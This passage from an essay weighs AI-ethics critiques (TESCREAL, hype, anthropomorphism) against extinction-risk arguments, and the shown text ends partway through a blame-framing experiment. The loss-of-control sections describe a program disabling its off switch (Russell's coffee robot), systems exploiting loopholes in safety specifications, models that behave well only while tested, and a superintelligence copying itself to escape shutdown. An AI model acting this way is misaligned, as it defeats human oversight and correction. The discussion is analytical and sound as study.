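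But unlike a laptop battery, which fails in a few known ways, a chatbot can fail in ways that depend on what its user types. Testers look for the hazards they have thought of, in the wordings they have thought of, and a model that refuses a request in English may grant it in another language or at the end of a long conversation. If the company chooses the hazards, it might check for nerve agents and never look at patient notes. And a model that passes every test may still be wrong for the hospital, which wanted to know what the product is good enough to do. So "nobody can test it for safety" is too strong, but Gebru could fairly say that no set of tests shows a general system to be safe for everything people might do with it.

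Some risk researchers start from the opposite view and reach a conclusion close to Gebru's. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues (2024), says governments should prepare for "AI systems that cannot be safely tested", meaning agents capable enough to recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Gebru would probably call this more machine-god talk, but a regulator who accepted either argument would have grounds for keeping some general systems off the market.

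### Seven movements under one acronym

If nobody can properly test an AGI, it is odd that so many companies want to build one. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres look for the explanation in what the builders believe.

The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to simplify a draft, as the two explain in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion. The people they were writing about were often involved in several movements at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the main organisation for effective altruism. Explaining these connections for each new name made the draft unmanageable, so Torres suggested one word for all the movements.

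| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically |
| Extropianism | An organised transhumanism of the early 1990s, devoted to boundless expansion |
| Singularitarianism | An AI that can improve itself will leave human intelligence far behind |
| Cosmism (its modern form) | Our descendants should settle space and re-engineer the universe |
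| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better; a community that Yudkowsky founded |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can |
| Longtermism | What our actions do to the far future matters most, or at least a great deal |

The "or" in the last row reflects a disagreement about what longtermism claims. Torres describes it as the view that the value of an action today depends almost entirely on its effects in the far future. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, describes it as the view that those effects are one of the most important considerations.

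The stronger version starts from an estimate, cited by Torres, that 10^58 people could live in the future. An action that lowers the probability of extinction by p would then save, on average, p × 10^58 lives. That exceeds the 1.3 billion people now living in severe poverty if p is more than about 10^-49. Practically any effort against extinction, however unlikely to work, would therefore save more lives on average than any effort against poverty.

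Torres finds this alarming, and says that reading about utopian movements that turned violent was one reason for leaving longtermism. If paradise for that many people is at stake, it is hard to say what anyone should refuse to do for it. Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements mostly treat such results as paradoxes and try to resolve them, and that Torres has found little evidence of anybody acting on them. Brennan also says that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon, so they aren't staking their lives on a one-in-a-billion chance. Their worry doesn't depend on the 10^58 future people either, since someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive today already expects 800 million deaths on average.

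### The claimed descent from eugenics

The historical part of the paper divides eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its supporters wanted people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and other people to have fewer, which would change a population over many generations. The second wave came with genetic engineering, which raised the prospect of changing individuals within one generation. Torres says first-wave eugenicists also developed transhumanism, by asking why anyone should stop at the best possible human being when they could create something better. An artificial mind superior to ours would be the next step. Gebru had expected the connection between AGI and eugenics to be indirect, but she changed her mind when she read Ben Goertzel, an editor of the first book on AGI, who hoped to create beings that were not human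 at all.

Historians support much of this. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier trace modern transhumanism to Britain after the First World War, especially to the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal. Both advocated a mixture of eugenics and genetic engineering, and Haldane wanted to prevent an "inevitably inefficient one per cent" of the population from being born. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, belonged to the same intellectual circle.

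The acronym leaves out much of this history. A line of descent does run from Haldane to OpenAI, but Haldane and Bernal were socialists who thought that humanity couldn't be transformed until capitalism was gone, and they would probably have wanted to nationalise the company. Haldane also criticised mainstream eugenicists for using obsolete biology to make inequalities of class and race look natural. Liberals and libertarians took over the movement only during and after the Cold War, and Bell and Taillandier think it has always been too divided to count as one ideology.

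James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, speak for that lost tradition in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", their reply to Gebru and Torres. They also discussed what is wrong with the acronym and what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" would be on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They have reason to complain that the acronym hides left-wing futurism, which has a century of history. But the label "conspiracy theory" seems unfair, because Gebru and Torres describe people who go to the same conferences, fund one another's projects and publish their opinions, none of which requires a secret plan.

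Even if every step in the claimed descent from eugenics were correct, it wouldn't tell us whether AI is dangerous. Galton also developed the statistical idea of regression, and a researcher can use it in a drug trial without having to defend Galton's views on breeding. An idea's origins matter more when people can't give reasons for holding it, because its history may then explain why they do. Gebru and Torres ask why so many people in the field treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence, and it is sensible to look to history for an answer. That history has little bearing on Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, because he gives reasons for it.

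Some critics take the argument too far. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a neutral comparison of the two camps, reports that a few of them trace every concern about controlling AI to eugenics.

Hinton and Bengio are counterexamples, since Gebru says that neither belonged to the bundle before he began to warn about extinction. She wonders whether scientists take up such views to feel important. That is a guess about their motives and doesn't address their arguments.

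### Whether the beliefs drive the race

Gebru and Torres also say that today the seven communities overlap, that the prejudices of the old eugenicists are "pervasive" in them, and that the communities' beliefs drive the race to AGI.

The overlap is well documented. Jaiswal reports that, as evidence of the prejudice, the paper cites offensive statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and support for Charles Murray, whose work on intelligence its authors regard as scientific racism. Quotations like these are good evidence about the people quoted, but showing that an attitude is pervasive among many thousands of people would require a survey. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* compares the label to the old joke that everyone from Aberdeen is mean with money.

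Brennan is more generous and thinks the acronym helps outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would notice how much they agree on, including that leaders should be elected. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that AI is among the most important technologies in history and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists fear AI and don't want to become posthuman.

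Yudkowsky and Andreessen also want opposite things. Yudkowsky would halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks any delay will lead to deaths. Torres knows this, and explains that the two sides imagine the same future but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's verdict that their visions are "more or less identical". That may be true of the distant future, but a government deciding whether to let a company train its next model will care much more about the disagreement.

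Gebru argues that the ideology driving the race suits the rich. In her account, billionaires who accept it aren't expected to give their money to people who are alive now. They can believe that humanity needs their intellect and investments, which makes a complaint of racial discrimination in one of their factories seem minor. Jaiswal lists Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Andreessen among the wealthy people the paper connects with the bundle, and says that together such people have put tens of billions of dollars into it.

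Still, belief probably explains the founding of these companies better than it explains their budgets. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI said they wanted to create AGI when few people took the idea seriously, and an ordinary businessman would have chosen a different goal. Once the products sell, a company like Microsoft can join in without having any view about posthumans. Gebru and Torres partly allow for this, since they say the ideologies drive the race even though many people in it don't share them.

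Brennan's harshest passages are about Torres's own politics. Torres has written in favour of slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies in intensive care. This is a serious question for Torres, but it doesn't apply to Gebru, who wants people to build more technology of a different kind. Brennan says the essay is mostly about Torres, and it doesn't address the argument about testing.

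### "Safety" as a defence

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to give up on AGI and work instead on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". Someone could accept this advice and reject all of the paper's claims about eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), for instance, objects to the goal because the term creates an illusion of consensus, which keeps researchers from discussing what they are trying to achieve.

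Gebru and Torres also claim that the language of safety helps companies escape accountability. A company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a guardian of humanity's future while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. This is easy because "safety" has two meanings. To a patient, safe transcription software gets the notes right, but to a company building AGI, "safety" may mean that humanity survives. The company can spend a fortune on survival and truthfully say it takes safety seriously, even if the patient's notes are no more accurate as a result.

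Fear of catastrophe can even become a reason to build AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI's hope that AGI will be "an amplifier of humanity" and its talk of "massive risks" on the way, and argues that such language presents a commercial project as a moral duty. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the TESCREAL paper, argues that the threat of apocalypse has made AGI's developers keener to build it first. It also argues that the "humanity" they mean to save excludes Black and other marginalised people.

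This account convincingly explains how a company could use the word to avoid responsibility. Knowing whether regulators and courts allow this requires evidence of how they respond.

### Utopia and doom as one sales pitch

Bender and Hanna argue in *The AI Con* that the "boosters", who promise abundance, and the "doomers", who predict extinction, are advertising the same product, because both tell the public that AI is immensely powerful and inevitable. In an April 2024 episode of DAIR's podcast, Hanna said that the accelerationists had positioned themselves against the people who fear extinction but shared their belief in AI's power.

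Gebru's favourite example is Musk. She thinks he has been perfectly consistent, though others call him inconsistent for warning about AI while building it. He warned of apocalypse when Google bought DeepMind, and then helped to start OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, he signed the letter calling for a pause, and then started xAI. Gebru says he announced xAI the day after signing. He actually announced it more than three months later, in July 2023, but she has the order of events right.

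Investors are an obvious audience for both stories, since a technology that might end the world must work, and one that works is worth money. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, describes a loop in which trillions of dollars of investment depend on hype and then generate more of it. It also helps the companies if AI seems inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that two essays about the coming of AGI present it as the next in a long series of historical ages. Decisions that particular firms and investors made for their own reasons then look like the course of history, which nobody chose and nobody can sensibly oppose.

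This argument fits an executive who promises paradise and warns of extinction in the same speech. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares much less well, because they agree that AI could be deadly but want to stop its development, not sell it. Their warnings might still help AI companies, which may even quote them in marketing. Finding out whether extinction warnings have helped the companies in practice means looking at who gained from them.

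### Good news, demons and the end of the world

The comparison with religion comes partly from technology leaders' own language. Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on his investment firm's website in 2023, and Gebru and Hanna read parts of it aloud on the podcast. "I am here to bring the good news," he writes, and Hanna compared him to Jesus and the apostles. He also promises that our descendants "will live in the stars". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* quotes his view that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people slowed it down. Musk told an audience at MIT in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

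A phrase like "good news" has ordinary uses, so it doesn't prove that the speaker worships anything. Scholars of religion have therefore looked more at the structure of the stories than at their vocabulary. Robert Geraci's 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" discusses the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who foresaw what Geraci called a "fantastic paradise" of robots and AI. Moravec's book came out in 1988, long before OpenAI or DeepMind existed, so today's companies can't have made the story up as marketing, though they may profit from it.

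In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) divides the plot into six stages. The world is in a bad state, a prophet gives warning, and a time of suffering follows. Humanity is then nearly destroyed, a higher power steps in, and paradise begins. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the time of suffering, and the higher power is the researcher who works out how to give a superintelligence human values. Thelot adds that such stories always sort people into the saved and the rest, and doubts that the poor will share in a digital heaven.

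Thelot also concludes that the likeness makes the warnings less important for policy and more interesting as a sign of ancient anxieties, but this doesn't follow. Thelot cites Wikipedia's list of more than two hundred failed dates for the end of the world, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who has calculated the date from scripture. But any such list can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to read it if a prediction had come true. Thelot's own example of a non-religious rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids are a real danger that astronomers have to watch for. The plot also fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't expect a brilliant researcher to step in at stage five and want governments to prevent events from going past stage two.

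### Critics who spread the hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for a mistake that critics make. Horning, in *The postman always rings twice*, explains it as taking the extravagant claims of developers and executives at face value. The critic and the company then disagree about whether the product will be terrible or wonderful, but both tell the public that it will be enormously powerful. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the page for a podcast with Vinsel, applies the idea to extinction, saying that people claim a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

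Vinsel was writing about critics, and his criticism applies to some of them. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology keep choosing to study whatever is newest and most hyped, including things that few people use yet. That complaint doesn't apply to Gebru's research on facial recognition and on data workers, but perhaps it does apply to spending an hour reading out a billionaire's manifesto.

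Companies can also use the term "criti-hype". LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". The word "imagined" matters because a warning is hype only if it exaggerates the danger, and judging that requires examining what the systems can do. Language models have also improved so much since 2021 that a claim that was extravagant then may be an ordinary description now.

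## How researchers of extinction risk answer

Most risk researchers say their argument doesn't depend on a machine having a mind. If they are right, the argument should still hold when restated in the sort of language that Bender and Inie recommend.

### Loss of control in neutral words

A company trains an AI system by adjusting its parameters until the output scores well on some measure, such as the number of clicks on a website or the number of automatic tests a piece of code passes. The company chooses the measure partly because it is easy to calculate, and the measure only roughly matches what anyone wants. In the cases the company has tried, though, a high score usually goes with a good result.

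The company and its customers then connect the system to email accounts, payment systems, other software and eventually machinery. Its output can now cause far more outcomes, including some that would score very well but that nobody would have chosen. The better the training worked, the more reliably the output leads to high scores, by whatever route. Some routes leave people unable to correct the system or switch it off, because doing either would lower the score. If the result is bad enough and people can't reverse it, they die or permanently lose their say over the future.

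In this version, only people want or choose anything, and companies act at almost every step. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the most popular textbook on AI, thinks the early steps have already happened. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he gives the example of social media companies, which scored their algorithms on clicks and ended up with algorithms that raised the score by changing what people like. Researchers still argue about how large this effect is, but it doesn't require the algorithms to have minds.

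A robot could disable its own off switch without fearing death. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), Russell imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose its program compares plans solely by the probability that the coffee arrives, and there is a 5% chance that somebody switches the robot off on the way. A plan that leaves the switch alone scores 0.95, while a plan that begins by disabling it scores almost 1, so the program selects the second plan.

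Russell's remedy is to leave the program uncertain about what people value. Suppose it assigns equal odds to a plan being worth +10 or −10 to its owner. If the program disables its off switch and goes ahead, the plan is worth 0 on average. If the switch still works, an owner who can tell the difference will stop the harmful version, which raises the average to 5 (half of 10 plus half of 0) and gives the program a reason to leave the switch alone. The advantage shrinks if the owner often presses the switch by mistake, and Russell admits that people are inconsistent and don't always act on their values.

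A company could also add rules. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio explains why this may not be enough. The company gives the system a main goal and a safety specification, which it can only write approximately and in ordinary language. Unless there are easy ways to reach the goal that satisfy the specification on every reading, a search for ways to reach it will tend to find readings of the specification that fit its wording but defeat its purpose. Bengio compares this to a team of lawyers looking for the most profitable thing a client can legally do.

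These examples assume a program that searches for whatever raises a fixed score, which a language model may not do. Its training selected parameters whose output scored well on the training examples, but the finished model won't necessarily produce whatever would score well somewhere new. Yudkowsky and Soares have a different worry, which starts from this gap between training and later behavior. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect a future system to take "strange actions that nobody asked for and nobody wanted" as a complex consequence of its training. The gap therefore makes Russell's story less certain without making the system easier to predict.

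The phrase "loss of control" can suggest that a machine takes control from somebody. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that people who write about it rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any machine gaining it. They say control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. An office that no longer finds out about its software's errors in time to fix them has lost some control, and this can happen even with simple software.

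The critics should like this definition, because it covers harms they already study. But it also weakens the connection with extinction, since an office can lose control of its payments while everybody in it remains safe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which uses methods from safety engineering, describes two ways that loss of control could lead to extinction. People might deliberately install a capable model in a power grid or a nuclear command system and then lose control of that system, or a model might spread itself through many systems. Someone could easily believe the first might happen and still consider the second a fantasy.

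### What remains in dispute

Gebru and Bender do not dispute that companies train systems on measures that miss what people want. Gebru herself complains that nobody can say what the right output of a general-purpose model would be. The critics disagree with risk researchers mainly about how much such systems will ever be able to do.

Bengio considers the objections "AIs just predict the next word" and "AIs cannot have true intelligence" irrelevant to the risk. He agrees that AI doesn't process information the way people do, but says the risk depends on which problems it can solve. He also considers consciousness irrelevant, since he thinks even superintelligence may not need it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a machine without a mind can't be dangerous, but it doesn't show that AI will gain dangerous abilities.

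Bengio bases his argument that AI could become much more capable on the steady improvement in test results, and on what would follow if an AI matched the best AI researchers. A company could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once, which would speed up the research that leads to better AI. In 2024 he acknowledged that chatbots reasoned and planned less well than people, but models have since become much better at both. Anyone who still thinks this kind of training can't produce such abilities disagrees with Bengio about engineering, and changing the vocabulary wouldn't settle that disagreement.

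Other sceptics attack the claim about the off switch. Russell quotes LeCun, who said there was no reason for AIs to have "self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." unless people built them in. Without the mental words, LeCun seems right about jealousy, which wouldn't raise a program's score, but wrong about self-preservation, because staying switched on raises nearly any score that takes time to earn. The size of the gain depends on how long the task takes. A program that adds up a column of figures in a second would gain almost nothing from disabling its off switch, while one that manages a factory for ten years might gain a lot.

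The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that the program might well contain that information, but the problems wouldn't count in its score. He compares it to a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 because it has become a better driver.

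People might also notice the danger and stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this as the "checkpoints" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it access terrible weapons and fail to turn it off. Each of these is a chance to intervene.

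Swoboda and colleagues have little hope that safeguards applied after a superintelligence is built would work. They adopt Bostrom's definition, on which a superintelligence greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain, and infer that it could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Much of this follows from the definition, so it won't persuade a reader who doubts that anyone could build such a system. Blake Richards and three co-authors, whose version of the argument Swoboda and colleagues discuss, had pointed out that a superintelligence would still depend on people for energy and computer chips. It couldn't produce a chip factory through persuasion alone, but it might persuade people to run one if they were well paid and didn't ask who the customer was.

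The psychologist Steven Pinker's suggestion for dealing with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Yudkowsky and Soares are asking governments to make sure that nobody does. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that developers will hold back on their own, because developers can't always predict what a new model will be able to do, and competing companies have reasons to play down risks. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that labs refused a six-month pause in 2023, when the labs had much less money to lose by stopping. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for the pause, but the paper lays out the argument in numbered premises that anyone can check.

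### Risk writers against anthropomorphism

Some risk writers objected to thinking of AI in human terms long before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, called anthropomorphism "flypaper for unwary scientists". He gives the example of William Paley, an eighteenth-century theologian who wondered how the complex order of life came about. Another example is old science-fiction magazine covers that show a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never considered why an alien would be attracted to a human.

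He also describes an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. People who said that God could attend to many things at once then retold stories as if God had to finish one task before starting another. A second group did the same, though less strongly, with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. This is rather good evidence for Bender and Inie's belief that people picture a person even when they know better.

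Yudkowsky applies the warning to arguments for his own side. His "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" is the leap from what an AI could do to what it will do. For example, someone might argue that because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. Another of his examples is the argument that we shouldn't build AI because a powerful one could wipe out humanity. He says this conclusion doesn't follow without some account of why the AI would do so.

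Yudkowsky prefers to talk about an "optimization process" where others talk about motives. He means a system that hits small targets in large search spaces. He compares it to a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the friend's turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Natural selection is also an optimization process, and it has no mind. The word "target" still slightly suggests someone taking aim, and Yudkowsky concedes that even separating ability from motive is a human way of dividing up the world.

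Russell also dismisses the film version of the threat, and in the Scientific American article he calls the theory of spontaneously evil machine consciousness "just silly". In a New York Times article, Russell (2019) wrote that machines have no objectives of their own and that people give them objectives. That is consistent with Gebru's view, and it makes the people who give a machine a bad objective responsible for it.

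Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AIs will turn on us because they resent unpaid work, although it would support their conclusion. They warn equally against "mechanomorphism", the expectation that every machine will behave like a lawnmower. The chess champion Garry Kasparov said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and in 1997 it beat him in a match. Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of positions for moves that led to a win, and some of those moves looked inspired even though it had no passion for chess.

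So these writers, at least, didn't come to fear extinction by mistaking software for a person, but their language isn't always neutral. Yudkowsky and Soares say they worry that a superintelligence "won't care what we want", and Russell writes that it will "already have thought of" the off switch. Their comparisons can also mislead. Russell invites readers to imagine that gorillas had created humans and regretted it, and Bengio mentions the European invasion of the Americas. Both want to illustrate a difference in power, but the Europeans also wanted land and gold, so a reader may easily imagine a greedy machine as well as a powerful one.

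Despite the warnings, some people who fear AI still talk about the hostile machine uprising that Russell finds silly. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the debate about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found four chains about such an uprising, from four speakers. It found five chains, also from four speakers, that made the argument Russell wants people to consider, in which AI is dangerous although it need not be conscious or resemble a human mind. These counts are small, but the two ideas appeared about equally often.

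### Warnings that accuse the builders

Risk researchers also deny that they are excusing anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, demand that governments halt the building of superintelligence, which means stopping particular companies from carrying out their plans. Russell tells his own profession that making AI optimise a fixed objective is "simply bad engineering".

Bengio attributes much of the danger to the profit motive. He compares AI companies to fossil-fuel companies and to the drug companies of the thalidomide era, which profited while other people were harmed. He complains that the technology lobby has defeated or watered down laws in many countries, and suggests that governments force AI companies to put independent scientists and representatives of civil society on their boards. He also says it is obvious to anyone who believes in democracy that elected governments, rather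 than chief executives, should decide whether future models are published for anyone to use.

In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio proposes that developers begin with AI that is not an agent. Such a system might be closer to the tools Gebru wants, each built for a particular job, than to a machine god, although Bengio would build it to protect people from agents.

The most careful reply about responsibility comes from a team that includes researchers on both catastrophic risk and present harms. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, call a system more agentic the more it has of four features:

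- People give it a task without specifying how to do it.
- It affects the world without a person in between.
- It behaves as if somebody had designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Its outputs depend on one another over a long period.

A system can be agentic without being conscious. A student who uses a search engine for a literature review still has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text. A program that does all of this when given only the topic is more agentic. A factory robot may run for months without an operator, but it isn't agentic in this sense because it can affect only the product it makes.

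Chan and colleagues then address the critics' objection that "AI agency" is a myth that masks human decisions. They agree that human-like language mystifies the technology and hides exploited workers, but they argue that people who think software can't have agency won't notice when they are giving up their own to it. They also dispute some accountability writers' claim that designers control whatever their programs do. Machine-learning systems do things their developers didn't foresee, and Chan and colleagues think a theory that ignores this will miss some of the harm.

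A company might try to excuse harm done by its AI system by saying it didn't control everything the system did. Chan and colleagues reply with a comparison from employment law, in which an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee hurts someone. The employer can't defend itself by saying it didn't control the employee's every movement, because its fault lies in having put that person in that job. Software has no money to pay damages, so if anything the company would owe more than an employer would.

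Calls to protect whistleblowers also suggest that people who warn of extinction don't blame only the machine. Anyone calling for these protections assumes that managers know about dangers and may conceal them. In July 2024, as Swoboda and colleagues recount, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks.

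What Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty blames humans alone, not the machine. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through some human failing, such as recklessness or greed, and we have good reasons to correct those failings anyway. The conclusion is that we have little need to spend much on studying superintelligence.

Researchers of extinction risk accept that ordinary care would prevent many serious harms. But AI researchers who each behave sensibly might still create a danger together, if somebody combines their results in a way none of them considered. If that counts as a human failing, so does every harm from any technology, and saying that human failings cause the harm is true but useless. Somebody also has to work out which failings matter. An engineer who trusts a test that the system can recognise as a test will look careless only after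 someone has studied how such tests go wrong. We also can't count on experts to see the danger coming, since Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about it that at least one of them must be badly mistaken.

### An accusation that is also an advertisement

Accusing a company of endangering the world can also make its product sound magnificent. The writer Mark O'Connell spent months among people who feared AI for a book he published in 2017, and he didn't believe them. He returned to the subject in The Irish Times in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest at how it was building superintelligence. He wrote that a product that could wipe out humanity in the wrong hands could surely do extraordinary things in the right ones and make its investors even richer.

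This objection is stronger for AI than for most products. Nobody thought thalidomide was a better sedative because it harmed babies. But in the argument that people could lose control of AI, the system is dangerous because it is so capable, so anyone who repeats the warning also has to repeat the boast about its capabilities.

The part about the right hands is weaker. Risk researchers say that nobody knows how to direct such a system. If so, there are no right hands, and a company can't profit for long from a machine it can't direct. Russell makes a similar point about nuclear power. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl badly damaged the industry, and from 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much new capacity a year as it had just before Chernobyl. But a warning is easier to ignore than an accident. An investor who half believes the warning may remember how powerful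 the product is and assume that the company will make it safe.

O'Connell does find some "poetic truth" in the extinction story. Bostrom once imagined a superintelligent AI that was told to make as many paper clips as possible and turned everything into paper clips, including us. O'Connell reads this as a description of the technology industry, which in his view treats human lives as raw material for profit. Bengio also compares AI to companies, but he takes their behaviour as evidence that the story could come true. Companies already find gaps between what a law says and what legislators intended, and legislators have to keep patching them. He fears that we won't get as many chances to patch the rules for a superintelligence.

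### How much evidence a warning needs

In his essay, Bengio answers thirteen kinds of objection, several of which concern the burden of proof. He starts from the premise that nobody currently knows how to make a superintelligent system behave as its developers intend. Given what is at stake, he wants strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. Some people expect AGI only in several decades, and he replies that laws and treaties can also take decades. Others don't want to delay its benefits, but he says curing cancer a little later may be worth it if the delay makes it less likely that everyone dies.

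Gebru also puts the burden of proof on the companies when she asks for a law that makes them show they have tested their products. Those products already exist, whereas Bengio is asking for proof about systems that nobody has built. A sceptic might reasonably say that almost any invention would fail Bengio's test if people imagined a sufficiently advanced version of it.

Like Brennan, Bengio replies that the probability isn't tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. The survey covered AI researchers in general, not safety specialists, so the fear isn't confined to a small movement. But the figure is still based on guesses, and Bengio says that nobody has a quantitative model of this future and that he would trust the figure about as much as economists' long-term forecasts. The figure seems good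 enough to justify research and precautions, but not to decide how much a government should give up for them.

### What DeepMind's researchers conceded

In 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, researchers at DeepMind granted part of the critics' case. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) write under the heading "Accountability shift" that people may come to see a system with human-like attributes as responsible for its own output. This could obscure developers' responsibilities and make them less accountable. The report also cites research in which people responded socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew the chatbots weren't human, so labeling a chatbot as software might not prevent the shift.

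The admission carries some weight because DeepMind belongs to Google and builds such systems. But Weidinger and colleagues class the risks of human-like chatbots as "anticipated", which in their scheme means that someone still has to find out how likely they are and in what circumstances. They were also writing about products that pass for people, such as a chatbot that assures an anxious user that it is a fully qualified therapist. A risk researcher could want that chatbot off the market and still warn about loss of control.

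Their report leaves superintelligence out, so it doesn't address whether warnings about extinction shift responsibility in the same way.

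## Does describing AI as an agent make people blame companies less?

Grammar can change how much people blame someone for an accident. In *How much for a transitive?* (2010), Fausey and Boroditsky gave 236 Stanford students a story about a woman, Mrs. Smith, who accidentally starts a fire with her napkin as she gets up from a restaurant table. Some students read that "she toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth. The others read that "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth ignited. On average, the first group rated her blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the second at 4.01. The first group wanted her to pay an average of $935 of the $1,500 in damage, and the second $689.

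In another experiment the students also learned how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs. Smith. Those who read that she toppled the candle still wanted her to pay $153 more than the others did. Fausey and Boroditsky then asked 589 people online about the 2004 Super Bowl, where Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on television. Participants divided the blame between Timberlake, Jackson and chance. Timberlake got 39% if the text said that he tore the costume and 30% if it said that the costume tore, and the effect persisted among people who watched the video. Saying that he tore it also reduced the share assigned to chance from 43% to 34%, but hardly changed Jackson's.

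The candle result has held up fairly well. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) confirmed it with a large American sample in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*. Among Croatian students reading in Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment.

This supports part of the critics' case. If people blame Mrs. Smith less when she isn't the subject of the sentence, they might also blame a company less when it isn't the subject. But the experiments didn't give participants the option of blaming the candle. A sentence such as "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" replaces the company with something else that people may be willing to blame.

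How people judge an event can also affect how they describe it. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described it, and those who thought it was intentional were more likely to choose verbs that presented the person involved as causing it. Similarly, a journalist who writes that a chatbot "lied" may already think the chatbot is at fault. Counting such verbs in newspapers therefore can't show how they affect readers. To measure that effect, researchers have to assign the wording at random.

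### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closest to testing the critics' claim directly. They wrote two versions of a story about a company called Health A.I. and its language model, "Dr. A.I.", which recommends a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who follow the advice end up in hospital and one dies. The families prepare to sue the company.

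In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on "what it knew" about its users, and then "made an error". In the other version, the company attracts attention by creating Dr. A.I., the advice draws on "the company's data", and the dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Each of the 122 University of South Carolina students in the final sample read one version and rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients on separate scales that went up to 100.

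| Average responsibility | Agentive version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.07 | 69.29 |
| AI | 49.89 | 49.14 |
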